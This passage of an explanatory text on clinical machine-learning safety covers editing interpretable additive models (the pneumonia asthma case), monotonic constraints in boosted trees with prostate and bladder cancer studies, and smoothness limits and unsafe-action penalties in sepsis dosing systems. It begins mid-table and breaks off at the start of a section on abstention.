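|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees added in sequence) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | 0.783 |

The differences on pneumonia are small enough that chance may explain some of them. More importantly, the readable model did about as well as the unreadable ones or better on both tasks, which supports Rudin's view that simplicity may not reduce accuracy. Some of the readable model's accuracy came from detail that a doctor would have left out. When the researchers replaced the continuous inputs with ranges that medical experts had defined for the 1990s project, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

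Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two effects the 1990s team hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed to investigate, and to remove or redraw both terms if they were right.

Other curves revealed problems in the records. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients had a value of zero and none had a value between 40 and 120. The model's curve still covers that range, but no patients determine its shape there. If a hospital later entered a measured heart rate of 80, the model would use this unsupported part of the curve.

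The age curve is flat at −0.27 for patients under 50. It crosses zero at about 70, then climbs to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It has small jumps at 67 and 86 and falls above 100, so a patient aged 105 appears safer than one aged 95.

Many Americans of that period retired at about 65, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity, insurance and willingness to seek care could explain the jump at 67. The jump at 86 may have occurred because doctors treated patients over 85 differently, but the error bars there are wider and it may be an artefact. The fall above 100 probably results from having so few patients of that age, though people who live that long may also be unusually robust. In a later set of slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. The sharp change near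 a blood pressure of 80 in the same pneumonia data fits that description. For the fall above 100, he recommends forcing the curve never to decrease, which the next section explains.

Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. Nobody could verify a claim that broad, but the pneumonia model alone learned nearly that many.

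### Editing one patient's score

An editor can delete a term from the model, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or redraw it. In the following example, a 45-year-old man with asthma has pneumonia, and the hospital treats patients at home if their predicted risk of death is below 5%. The baseline and the value for age match the published model, and the other numbers are illustrative.

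| Contribution to log-odds | Original model | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| All other terms | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Total | −3.37 | −2.87 | −2.37 |
| Predicted risk of death | 3.3% | 5.4% | 8.5% |

He would go home under the original model and be admitted under either edited version. If his other terms had added up to −0.60 instead of −0.40, deleting the asthma term would have raised his predicted risk only to 4.4%, and he would still have gone home. Deleting the term makes asthma irrelevant to the prediction, although the doctors believed that asthma was dangerous.

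The redrawn term's value can't be estimated from the records, because they contain few, if any, asthmatics who went without special care, and it would be unethical to collect such data deliberately. The +0.50 is therefore the opinion of whoever drew it. Setting it too low leaves asthmatics in danger, and setting it too high fills hospital beds with people who could have recovered at home.

The edited model will also look worse in ordinary tests. Suppose the hospital admits men like this one, treats them aggressively, and 3% of them die. In a calibration check, a predicted risk of 8.5% will then look much too high. But the check uses deaths among patients who received special treatment, while the doctors wanted to estimate the risk without it. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would be right to use the original curve, since it only needs to know how many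 asthmatics will survive.

Caruana and colleagues do not report the pneumonia model's AUC after removing the asthma term, but it would probably change very little. AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. If 5% of patients had asthma, about one in ten of these pairs would include an asthmatic. Even if removing the term switched a tenth of those pairs from correctly to incorrectly ranked, the AUC would fall by only about 0.01.

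### How an edit can fail

Removing asthma from the inputs before training is a bad repair. Caruana (2017) argues in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that it hides the problem and makes it harder to correct, because related inputs can carry the same effect. The pneumonia records include related inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. Suppose that asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.50, that 60% of wheezing patients have asthma and that almost nobody else does. A model trained without the asthma input would lower the log-odds of every wheezing patient by roughly 0.3. Asthmatics who wheeze would still look safer than they are, and so would people who wheeze for other reasons.

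Caruana therefore advises designers to keep suspect inputs, let the model learn the pattern and then edit the term. This works better than removing them, but some of the effect may remain in other terms. One of the 46 inputs is a count of existing diseases, including asthma. Editing the asthma term doesn't change what the model learned about patients with one disease, some of whom had asthma and received better care because of it.

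Pairs of inputs cause a similar problem. Caruana illustrates it with the formula y = 10x, which is the same as 100x − 90x. A model could likewise put the effect of asthma in its own curve, in a pair such as asthma and age, or partly in each. An editor who deletes only the curve might then leave half the effect in place. Fitting the single curves first reduces this danger, since the pairs then receive only what is left over. Later changes can bring it back. When Caruana smoothed the age curve, the fall above 100 seemed to disappear, but such smoothing can push detail into the pairs.

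How the program fitted the curves also affects what an editor sees. Caruana and colleagues tried a version of the pneumonia model that used splines, smooth curves made of joined pieces. It captured the general rise in risk with age but missed finer detail, so a doctor reading it would have had less reason to ask about ages 67 and 86. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared many ways of fitting additive models and found that equally accurate models can differ or even contradict each other. Models that used only a few inputs could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. The study favours additive models built from trees, the kind that Caruana, one of its authors, helped to develop.

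This weakens the claim that an additive model shows doctors what is in the data. They see one of several possible sets of curves, and they can't use the AUC to decide which set to trust. In his slides, Caruana recommends comparing the curves with those from other years or other datasets before acting on an oddity. A jump that appears in only one year or dataset is more likely to be an accident of the sample.

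Experts can also delete an effect that is real. In the pneumonia model, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients, and the added risk declined with age. A reviewer who expects risk to rise with age might flatten this pattern, and the model would then underestimate the danger to young people with cancer. Caruana and colleagues think the pattern reflects a difference between childhood and adult cancers. That is plausible, but so is the explanation for asthma, and it is easy to think of a plausible explanation for almost any curve. Before editing a curve, it is safer to look for evidence that the patients were treated differently, as they proposed to do for chest pain.

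Careful review becomes much harder as models grow. A doctor can look through the 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon, but the readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't examine them all and suggest sorting them by importance, but the order depends on how importance is measured. A dangerous term that applies to one patient in a thousand barely affects the AUC, so it would come near the bottom of a list sorted by loss of accuracy, but much higher in one sorted by the largest change a term can make to anyone's score.

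### Software for editing

Editing a curve by hand once meant changing numbers in a file. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced an open-source tool that lets doctors and data scientists reshape curves in a web browser. Two members of the team worked at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes two examples of editing with the tool and a user study.

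In one demonstration, the user replaces the pneumonia model's uneven rise in risk between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual one. This edit is fairly safe, because no known change in the body happens at 86, and a jump there is more likely to come from doctors' habits or a shortage of data. Little is at stake, too, since the whole rise from 82 to 86 in the 2015 model would raise a 10% risk to about 11.4%.

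As the user edits, one panel shows the model's updated performance and another shows which kinds of patient the change affects. The second panel is particularly useful for an edit like the asthma one, which matters a great deal to a small group but hardly alters average performance. A third panel keeps a history, so that users can record their reasons, compare versions and undo changes.

Deleting the asthma term would probably make the figures in the performance panel slightly worse, because the test patients with asthma received the same special care as those in the training data. A user who took this as a sign that the edit was a mistake could undo it and restore the dangerous effect.

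## Forcing risk to move in one direction: monotonic constraints

Editing a curve by hand, as Caruana did with the pneumonia model, works only if someone notices the fault. A designer who already believes that risk should never fall with age can build that rule into the training. This kind of rule, called a monotonic constraint, would prevent the model's predicted risk from falling above age 100, so nobody would have to correct it afterwards. It also works in models made of hundreds of trees, which nobody could read or edit curve by curve.

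Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give a formal definition. If a is the constrained input and r stands for all the patient's other inputs, predicted risk never falls as a rises if

f(a, r) ≤ f(a′, r) whenever a ≤ a′, for every possible r

A monotonic constraint is strict because it must hold for every combination of the other inputs. If the constraint is on age, predicted risk cannot fall as age increases, whether in diabetics, in people with normal kidneys or in any other group. For an input such as urine output, where more is better, designers reverse the constraint so that risk cannot rise as the input increases. In an additive model without pairwise interactions, they only have to stop a single curve from sloping the wrong way, because the other inputs don't affect it.

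The definition compares two values of the same input. Chen and Ye also describe rules that compare different inputs, such as requiring a recent missed payment to count for more than an old one. A clinical equivalent would require a heart attack last month to add at least as much risk as one ten years ago.

### How boosted trees obey the rule

Boosted trees are a common choice for hospital data. The training program adds small decision trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. A patient's score is the sum of the values in the leaves they land in, one leaf per tree. If no single tree's value can fall as age rises, the sum can't fall either, so the program can enforce a monotonic constraint on age one tree at a time.

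A monotonic constraint can require, for example, that predicted risk only rise with age. *A Unified Framework for Knowledge Intensive Gradient Boosting* (Kokel, Odom and colleagues, 2020) describes how two widely used programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, enforce such constraints.

1. The program considers a split, such as under 70 against 70 and over, and calculates the value each side would get. If the older side would get the lower value, it rejects the split.
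2. If the split passes, the program takes the midpoint between the two values as a boundary.
3. Any later leaf on the younger side must have a value at or below the boundary, and any later leaf on the older side must have one at or above it. This applies even when the later splits use other inputs.

The third step prevents a less obvious violation. Suppose the younger side gets −0.2 and the older side +0.4, so the boundary is +0.1. The program then splits only the younger side, by blood oxygen, and the best-fitting value for younger patients with low oxygen is +0.5. Without the boundary, a man with low oxygen would get +0.5 from this tree at 69 and +0.4 at 70. With it, his value at 69 cannot exceed +0.1.

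A limit of +0.4 would have kept the two ages in order, so the boundary is tighter than it needs to be. Kokel and colleagues call the method very restrictive for this reason. Later trees can make up some of the loss, for instance by splitting on oxygen first and adding risk for low oxygen at every age.

### What happens when the data disagree

Suppose a hospital's records contain 300 patients aged 80 to 89, of whom 42 died (14%), and 100 patients aged 90 and over, of whom 12 died (12%). A split at 90 would give the older group a lower estimated risk, so the program rejects it. Both groups stay in one leaf and share an estimate of 13.5% (54 deaths in 400 patients).

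Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2005) note in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* that when the data break the rule, the best fit always makes the two estimates equal. They have to move towards each other until they meet, and moving them further would worsen the fit. The constraint therefore stops the model from predicting that people in their nineties are at lower risk, but doesn't make it predict that they are at higher risk. Altendorf and colleagues consider it debatable whether designers want this, and they offer an optional minimum gap. With a required gap of one percentage point, the estimates here would be about 13.3% and 14.3%.

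The fall from 14% to 12% could easily be noise. If both groups had the same true risk, samples of this size would differ by at least two points about six times in ten. If the true risk above 90 were 16%, pooling would reduce the error for that group from 4 points to 2.5, but it would introduce a half-point error for patients in their eighties.

If the fall is real, perhaps because people who reach 90 are unusually robust, the constraint makes the model overestimate the risk of the oldest patients by 1.5 points and underestimate that of the others by half a point. The model can also no longer rank the two groups, so the AUC from age group alone would drop from 0.516 to 0.5 among these 400 patients. Even a small loss of AUC can change decisions near a treatment threshold, and this effect is measured as net benefit in a later section.

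A hospital can't tell from these 400 patients which case it is in. A designer who adds the constraint decides in advance to treat every fall in risk as noise, however many patients it is based on.

### Constraints that bend

Kokel and colleagues propose a softer rule that large amounts of data can overrule. Their example comes from freight. Prices generally rise with distance, but a driver returning home may charge less for a long trip, and a strict rule would erase that pattern. Instead of rejecting splits, their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

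squared error + (λ/2) × Σ ζ²

Here ζ is the size of a violation, the average on the side that should be lower minus the average on the side that should be higher. The sum includes only positive values of ζ. A designer can also set a tolerance so that small violations add no penalty. The designer chooses the weight λ according to how much they trust the rule compared with the data.

The program builds each tree in the ordinary way, then corrects its leaves. It raises the side that is too low and lowers the other, each by (λ/2) × ζ divided by the number of patients on that side. The table shows this correction applied once to the example, treating the risks as the leaf values.

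| λ | Estimate, ages 80 to 89 | Estimate, ages 90 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 13.0% |
| 150 | 13.5% | 13.5% |

A λ of 150 gives the same result as the strict rule. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, the same λ would move the estimates only to 13.95% and 12.15%. Four thousand patients are better evidence that the fall is real, and most of it remains in the estimates.

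With a soft constraint, the designer gives up the guarantee of monotonicity, as Kokel and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. They report better results than strict methods on most of their datasets, but a hospital that wants to promise its staff that the score never falls as creatinine rises can't use a soft constraint to do so.

### Prostate cancer: equal accuracy, different predictions

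The most thorough clinical test of strict constraints is *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025). It used a US cancer registry to predict whether men would be alive ten years after surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. The data covered 85,432 patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005, with 23 inputs for each. About three quarters of the men survived the ten years.

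To choose the constraints, they asked five clinicians how an increase in each input would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They took the inputs on which a majority agreed, discussed them with their main clinical collaborator and settled on nine: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the blood marker PSA, and the two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look. An increase in any of them could never raise predicted survival.

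They then trained XGBoost with and without the constraints on 68,345 of the patients. The AUC on the remaining 17,087 was 0.77 for both models. But the unconstrained model's predicted survival implausibly went up and down as tumour stage, PSA and one of the Gleason patterns worsened. This happened even at values that many patients had, so a shortage of data can't fully explain it.

To see whether the amount of data mattered, the team repeated the comparison with 18 training set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples at each size. The constraints improved accuracy with 100 and 200 patients, but at every larger size the two models performed about equally well.

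The two models were equally accurate but made different predictions. The researchers measured the average gap between the models' predicted probabilities, and how often the models disagreed about which of two patients was more likely to survive. Both measures were highest with the smallest training sets and fell as the sets grew, but they levelled off above zero. This disagreement is an example of predictive multiplicity, which a later section covers.

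Vallon and colleagues tested whether any constraint would have been harmless, given how much freedom the data left. They reversed all nine constraints, so that worse disease could never lower predicted survival, and accuracy was significantly worse at every size. The original constraints did not reduce accuracy because the clinicians had the directions right.

The team also tested whether clinicians could tell the two models apart. Six clinicians each compared predictions for 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw one bar chart per model, made with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Each chart showed the five largest contributions. The clinicians picked the prediction they thought was better, without knowing how the models differed.

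They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), about what chance would produce. Their confidence was almost the same whichever model they chose, at about 2.6 out of 5. They chose the constrained model more often when the two charts differed more. Each extra unit of difference raised the odds of choosing it by about a third (the average difference was about 5 units).

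Vallon and colleagues emphasise this trend as evidence that clinicians can recognise the better-behaved model. The overall result is less encouraging, especially since the team deliberately picked pairs of models that differed a lot. The charts may be part of the problem, because a bar for one man with a PSA of 8 can't show that the model would have predicted better survival at a PSA of 12. In earlier work on dementia-screening rules, described in a later section, experts could read the rules themselves, and they preferred those with the expected directions.

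### When a constraint costs accuracy

Other comparisons have been less favourable. *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy* (Ben-David, Sterling and Tran, 2009) tested eight methods on 15 real datasets. Five were designed for ordered categories, such as low, medium and high risk, and three ignored the order. The five had no meaningful statistical advantage over the other three. Those that guaranteed monotonic results did no better than a rule that always guesses the most common category, so on these datasets the guarantee seems to have removed nearly all the accuracy the methods could have gained from the data.

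The two findings are compatible because Vallon and colleagues constrained 9 carefully chosen inputs out of 23 and left the rest unconstrained, while older monotonic methods often applied the rule much more broadly. Some of the older methods that Kokel and colleagues list relabelled training cases that broke the rule, or removed whole branches of a tree. In noisy records, where many sicker patients survive and healthier ones die, these changes can discard a lot of information.

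The reasons for the loss of accuracy are clearer in credit scoring, where lenders use the same programs. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted trees with and without constraints on five public datasets. The table gives the average loss over three programs, as a percentage of the unconstrained result. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so it also penalises poor calibration.

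| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Worsening of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The loss was largest on the dataset with 41 constraints. Each constraint can be slightly wrong, and the errors add up. The smallest dataset had a smaller loss, although its test set of 300 loans was too small to measure the loss precisely. For a model with an AUC of 0.85, a loss of 2.4% would be about 0.02, which many hospitals would accept. The Brier score worsened much more, which a team that reported only the AUC would have missed. That is more worrying for medicine, because doctors act on the probabilities.

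Constraints should therefore help when the training data include few patients and the constrained directions are correct. Altendorf and colleagues found the largest gains with fewer than ten training examples. With plenty of data and a handful of correct constraints, accuracy should barely change. It should fall when designers constrain many inputs, or when the true relationship changes direction.

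A constraint does not guarantee a good model, even in tiny samples. One of the five datasets that Altendorf and colleagues used recorded survival after breast cancer surgery. They required predicted survival to fall with age and with the number of cancerous lymph nodes. Both assumptions seem safe, but always guessing the most common outcome beat their constrained model.

### Inputs that are dangerous at both extremes

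Body temperatures of 34°C and 40°C are both dangerous, so a constraint that only lets predicted risk rise with temperature would produce a serious error. Suppose that 10 of 50 cold patients die (20%), 45 of 900 patients with normal temperatures (5%) and 8 of 50 with high fevers (16%). The constraint doesn't allow the drop from 20% to 5%, so the program pools the first two groups, with 55 deaths in 950 patients, and gives both the same predicted risk of 5.8%. Because only 50 of the 1,000 patients are cold, the average loss may not rise enough for anyone to notice the error.

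The simplest remedy is to leave temperature unconstrained. Another is to replace it with two inputs, degrees below 37°C and degrees above 37°C, and allow predicted risk only to rise as either increases. Predicted risk then has to fall as temperature rises towards 37°C and rise beyond it. Someone has to choose the turning point, which is easy for temperature but harder for blood pressure, because a reading that is normal for a healthy woman of 25 may be dangerously low for a man with long-standing hypertension.

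Intensive-care models often use the lowest and highest readings of the day, which makes monotonic constraints easier to apply. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) presents a points score in which risk can only fall as the lowest systolic pressure rises. This constraint is reasonable because a separate input can account for the danger of very high pressure.

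The same score also constrains the Glasgow Coma Scale. Without the constraint, patients with the worst total, 3, looked safer than those with 6. The researchers say the constraint protects against fitting noise, yet they also call the reversal a realistic reflection of the training data. If the reversal is realistic, the constraint removes a pattern in the records because doctors don't believe it, which is more like the asthma edit than like removing noise.

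### Bladder cancer: when the whole trend runs backwards

In the example with patients over 80, the data contradicted the rule only at one end of the range, but in a British bladder cancer trial they contradicted it almost everywhere. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) predicted whether the cancer would return in 435 patients whose tumours had not grown into the bladder muscle. It returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, the mildest, but in only 28.4% of those at T1, which is more advanced. The researchers think the sicker patients received more intensive treatment, though the trial had no data to test this directly.

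For each patient, they changed one input to the next worse value, left the others alone and recorded whether the model's predicted risk fell. Raising the tumour stage lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of cases, by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Adding carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the cancer, lowered it in 90.2%.

Constraining seven inputs reduced these figures to zero. The AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference well within chance. Calibration had not revealed the problem, and neither had plots of each input's importance, because they don't show direction. The signs of the SHAP values did flip, however, so a reviewer who checked them could have caught it.

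Advanced tumours appeared less dangerous throughout the data, so the constrained model could only flatten the effect of stage, as in the pooling example. It didn't learn that advanced tumours are more dangerous. Of the 18 inputs, tumour stage fell to 17th in importance and carcinoma in situ to last. Abbas and colleagues accept this, arguing that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect. But a doctor who hears that the model "respects" tumour stage might assume that a T1 tumour raises the score, when it has almost no effect.

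Constraining the model has a similar effect to deleting the asthma term, and related inputs can undermine it in the same way. The researchers removed combined scores that contained the stage, but they kept an input for whether a patient had received a first course of treatment. If sicker patients were more likely to get that treatment, some of the reversal could return through this unconstrained input.

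The study is also small. The researchers calculated that a model with 18 inputs needs 1,454 patients, but they had 435, enough for about five inputs. They tested the model only on patients from the same trial.

### On average, or for every patient

Vallon and colleagues looked for wrong-way effects in averages. They set every test patient's PSA to one value, averaged the predictions, moved to the next value and plotted the results. Such a plot can rise even when the predicted risk falls for some patients. If a higher creatinine adds 5 points of risk for 80 patients and subtracts 10 points for another 20, the average still rises by 2 points.

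This happened in the bladder study. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences, and the unconstrained model generally reflected that, but adding tumours lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of the individual checks. The overall trend for age was also upward, but moving a patient to the next higher age lowered the predicted risk in 40% of checks. A strict constraint in XGBoost prevents these drops for every patient because the program enforces it in every branch of every tree. The soft constraint of Kokel and colleagues compares averages on the two sides of a split, so it can't guarantee that individual patients won't see such drops.

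Even the strict guarantee covers only a change in one input while the rest stay the same, and patients' inputs rarely change one at a time. A man whose kidneys are failing may have a higher creatinine, a lower urine output and a new drug on his chart within the same hour. If the model treats the drug as a sign of good care, his score can fall even though the model satisfies the constraints on creatinine and urine output.

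### Constraints in hospital scores

Developers of intensive-care models have begun to use constraints routinely. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* describes an XGBoost model in which predicted risk can't fall as creatinine or the dose of blood-pressure drugs increases, and can't rise as urine output increases. The stated aim is to prevent reversals caused by noise or missing values. The constraint on drug dose makes sense for prediction because patients on high doses are usually sicker, but it isn't evidence that the drugs cause kidney injury.

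Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, went further by requiring whole-number points that never fall as a measurement worsens. Their score, based on a standard measure of organ failure, had an AUC of 0.811 for predicting death in intensive care, compared with 0.818 for unconstrained XGBoost and 0.751 for a version with the traditional points. The 0.007 gap between the score and XGBoost reflects all the constraints together, including whole numbers and simple addition, so the monotonic rule alone probably reduced the AUC by less. The main analysis excluded 90% of the available patients because they lacked at least one measurement, and the score has not yet been tested on patients from another database.

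Practice on ordinary wards is harder to establish. eCARTv5, a boosted-tree score with 97 inputs that US regulators have cleared, predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.834 on 1.8 million past admissions, against 0.766 for NEWS, a widely used score that nurses can add up by hand. The paper's main text mentions no monotonic constraint and leaves further details of the training to a supplement. A hospital could check how the score behaves with the test from the bladder study, which requires only being able to change an input and read the new score.

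Such a test should include missing values, which a monotonic constraint doesn't cover because a missing value is neither higher nor lower than a measured one. Doctors tend to order a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen, only when a patient is getting worse. eCARTv5 keeps the result for 24 hours and then treats it as missing. If a patient has a high lactate on Monday morning and no repeat test, their score could change by Tuesday morning even if their condition hasn't. A constraint on lactate would not determine whether the score went up or down.

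## Limiting what the system may output: no abrupt dose changes, no score for unfamiliar patients

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction in which a score can move, but not how far it can move at once. It also does not stop the software from presenting a score as reliable for a patient unlike anyone in its training data. Designers can address both problems by limiting how much the output changes from one moment to the next and by having the software give no score for such patients.

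### How a smoothness limit works

A smoothness condition says that the output can change by at most a constant times the change in the inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

Here x and x′ are two sets of inputs, |x − x′| is the distance between them, and L is a constant that the designer chooses. In the first section's invented example, a 2 mmHg fall in blood pressure raised a woman's predicted risk from 9% to 15%, which is 3 percentage points per mmHg. If L were 0.5 points per mmHg, the same fall could raise her predicted risk to at most 10%. If a model has several inputs, designers have to rescale them first, because a one-unit change in creatinine matters far more than a change of 1 mmHg in blood pressure.

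The constant also limits how strongly the model can react to real deterioration. With L at 0.5, a fall in pressure from 120 to 80 can add no more than 20 points of risk. If the designer sets L too low, the score will barely respond to dangerous values, the fault Pias and colleagues found when they tested models that predict hospital deaths.

One way to enforce a limit is to add a penalty during training:

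average loss + λ × average of max(0, size of change − limit)

Changes within the limit incur no penalty, and larger ones incur a penalty that grows the further they exceed it. As with the soft monotonic constraints of Kokel and colleagues, the model can still break the rule if doing so reduces the loss enough.

The alternative is for the software to cap dose changes when the model is in use. If a patient is receiving 0.10 units of a drug, the model recommends 0.80 and the cap allows a change of 0.20, the screen shows 0.30. The cap is always enforced, but the model was trained without it and may never have recommended a dose of 0.30.

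Designers of dosing systems often limit the change from one dose to the next, however much the patient has changed in between. This is simpler than a true smoothness condition, but it can fail badly in an emergency.

### Abrupt doses in a sepsis model

Patients with severe sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) examines a published model that recommends doses of both. The model's developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that earns the largest total reward. In the version Jia and colleagues trained, the program gained 15 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if the patient had died, with smaller rewards during treatment for better organ function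 and lower lactate. None of the rewards was for keeping doses steady.

Before looking at the model's performance, two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers listed what could go wrong when a patient receives a vasopressor. They used a method from the chemical industry that applies guide words such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to each step of the work. Most of the six hazards they found were obvious, such as giving no drug or the wrong one. Another was a sudden change between consecutive doses. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can quickly cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

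An abrupt dose change is easy to miss in ordinary testing, because each dose may look reasonable by itself. The team identified 19 possible causes, including a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic mistake and a doctor who accepts the change because the software recommended it.

They then found the largest single change in dose for each of 2,160 test patients and counted how many of these changes exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doses above 0.5 already count as high.

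| Source of the doses | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 | 3% |
| Original policy | 756 | 35% |
| Modified policy | 170 | 8% |

Jia and colleagues produced the modified policy by giving the model a new input, the change relative to the previous dose, and adding a training penalty for changes above 0.75. They concluded that the modified policy met their requirement that sudden changes be close to doctors' practice, although it still made sudden changes at almost three times the doctors' rate.

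The limit of 0.75 was also loose. The policy chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between the lowest and highest levels exceeded it. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it wasn't penalised and doesn't appear in the table. The policy also couldn't raise the dose gradually above 0.27, because the next level was 0.786. Adding more dose levels might have smoothed the dosing as much as the penalty did.

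The comparison measures jumps in dose, not survival, so it can't show whether patients would do worse under the steadier policy. It also relies on records of patients whose doses were chosen by doctors. If the model chose the doses, they would affect the patient's blood pressure and so the model's next recommendation, which might make its doses steadier or more erratic than the test suggests.

### Four unsafe decisions

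The AI Clinician is another reinforcement-learning system that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four decisions that experts considered unsafe and checked how often the system recommended them. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

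| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, more than 10 litres of fluid retained, high central venous pressure | Highest fluid dose | 37% |

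In three of the four situations, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe decisions than doctors made. In the fourth, withholding fluid from patients with low pressure on both measures, the difference was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error.

Across 984,269 decision points in the training data, doctors had made one of the four unsafe decisions 21,489 times. The original system recommended one of them 20,079 times and the retrained system 18,929 times. Retraining with the penalty reduced the system's unsafe recommendations by only about 6%, so most of them remained. Festor and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, that the retrained system's total is 12% below the doctors'.

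A filter could have blocked every recommendation that met one of the four definitions, because software can check for them. Someone would then have to decide what the system should recommend instead. The filter would also block such recommendations when they were right. Festor and colleagues note that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure far above normal on purpose, for example when arteries in the brain narrow after a haemorrhage. They also suspect that doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, since those left untreated had milder organ failure and lower lactate. Some dying patients probably remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them.

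For these reasons, 54% is not the doctors' error rate, and the comparison doesn't show that the AI Clinician is safer than they are. Doctors knew things about their patients that the records left out. Penalizing every such decision can also train the system to avoid treatments that some patients need.

Festor and colleagues argue that the constraints reduce performance only slightly. The estimated value of the policy, measured in reward points, fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors' decisions. However, the new reward includes the penalties, so the value could fall even if every patient did equally well. The team did not assess outcomes, because it is hard to estimate from the records what would have happened under decisions that doctors didn't make. The effect of the constraints on deaths is therefore unknown for both systems.

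### When a patient collapses

Suppose a woman with sepsis has a mean blood pressure of 70 and is receiving no vasopressor. Within minutes, her pressure drops to 40. A doctor may want to start a high dose at once, but a system with a cap of 0.20 per step can recommend only 0.20. If it updates its advice every hour, it will not reach 0.60 until two hours after the collapse.

In Jia and colleagues' data, doctors made a very large dose change for 60 patients. Some of these changes were probably responses to emergencies, and a strict cap of 0.75 would have prevented them all. Jia and colleagues avoided this by aiming for the doctors' rate instead of zero and by using a penalty, which still allows an abrupt change when the expected reward is large enough. But a policy could match the doctors' rate by making abrupt changes for 60 stable patients and none in an emergency. To rule this out, someone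 would have to check which patients had the abrupt changes.

A true smoothness condition suits emergencies better than a cap on each step, because it allows a larger dose change when the patient has changed more. With L at 0.02 per mmHg, the dose can change by up to 0.06 when pressure falls by 3 mmHg, and by up to 0.60 when it falls by 30 mmHg. This works only if the inputs show the patient's collapse. If the last pressure reading is an hour old and predates the collapse, the system will still treat the patient as stable.

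A designer could also set a looser limit for increases than for decreases, or display the uncapped recommendation beside the capped one. The workflow that Jia and colleagues propose also offers some protection, because the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the model's and then makes the final decision. The doctor can therefore still exceed the cap, though the model's advice may sway them (a later section covers how clinicians respond to unsafe recommendations).

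### Refusing uncertain predictions

Abstention, where a system gives no output, belongs to Varshney's safe-fail category. In its simplest form, the system abstains when its confidence is low. For example, a model that estimates a 48% chance of an outcome would predict that the outcome won't happen, but with only 52% confidence.

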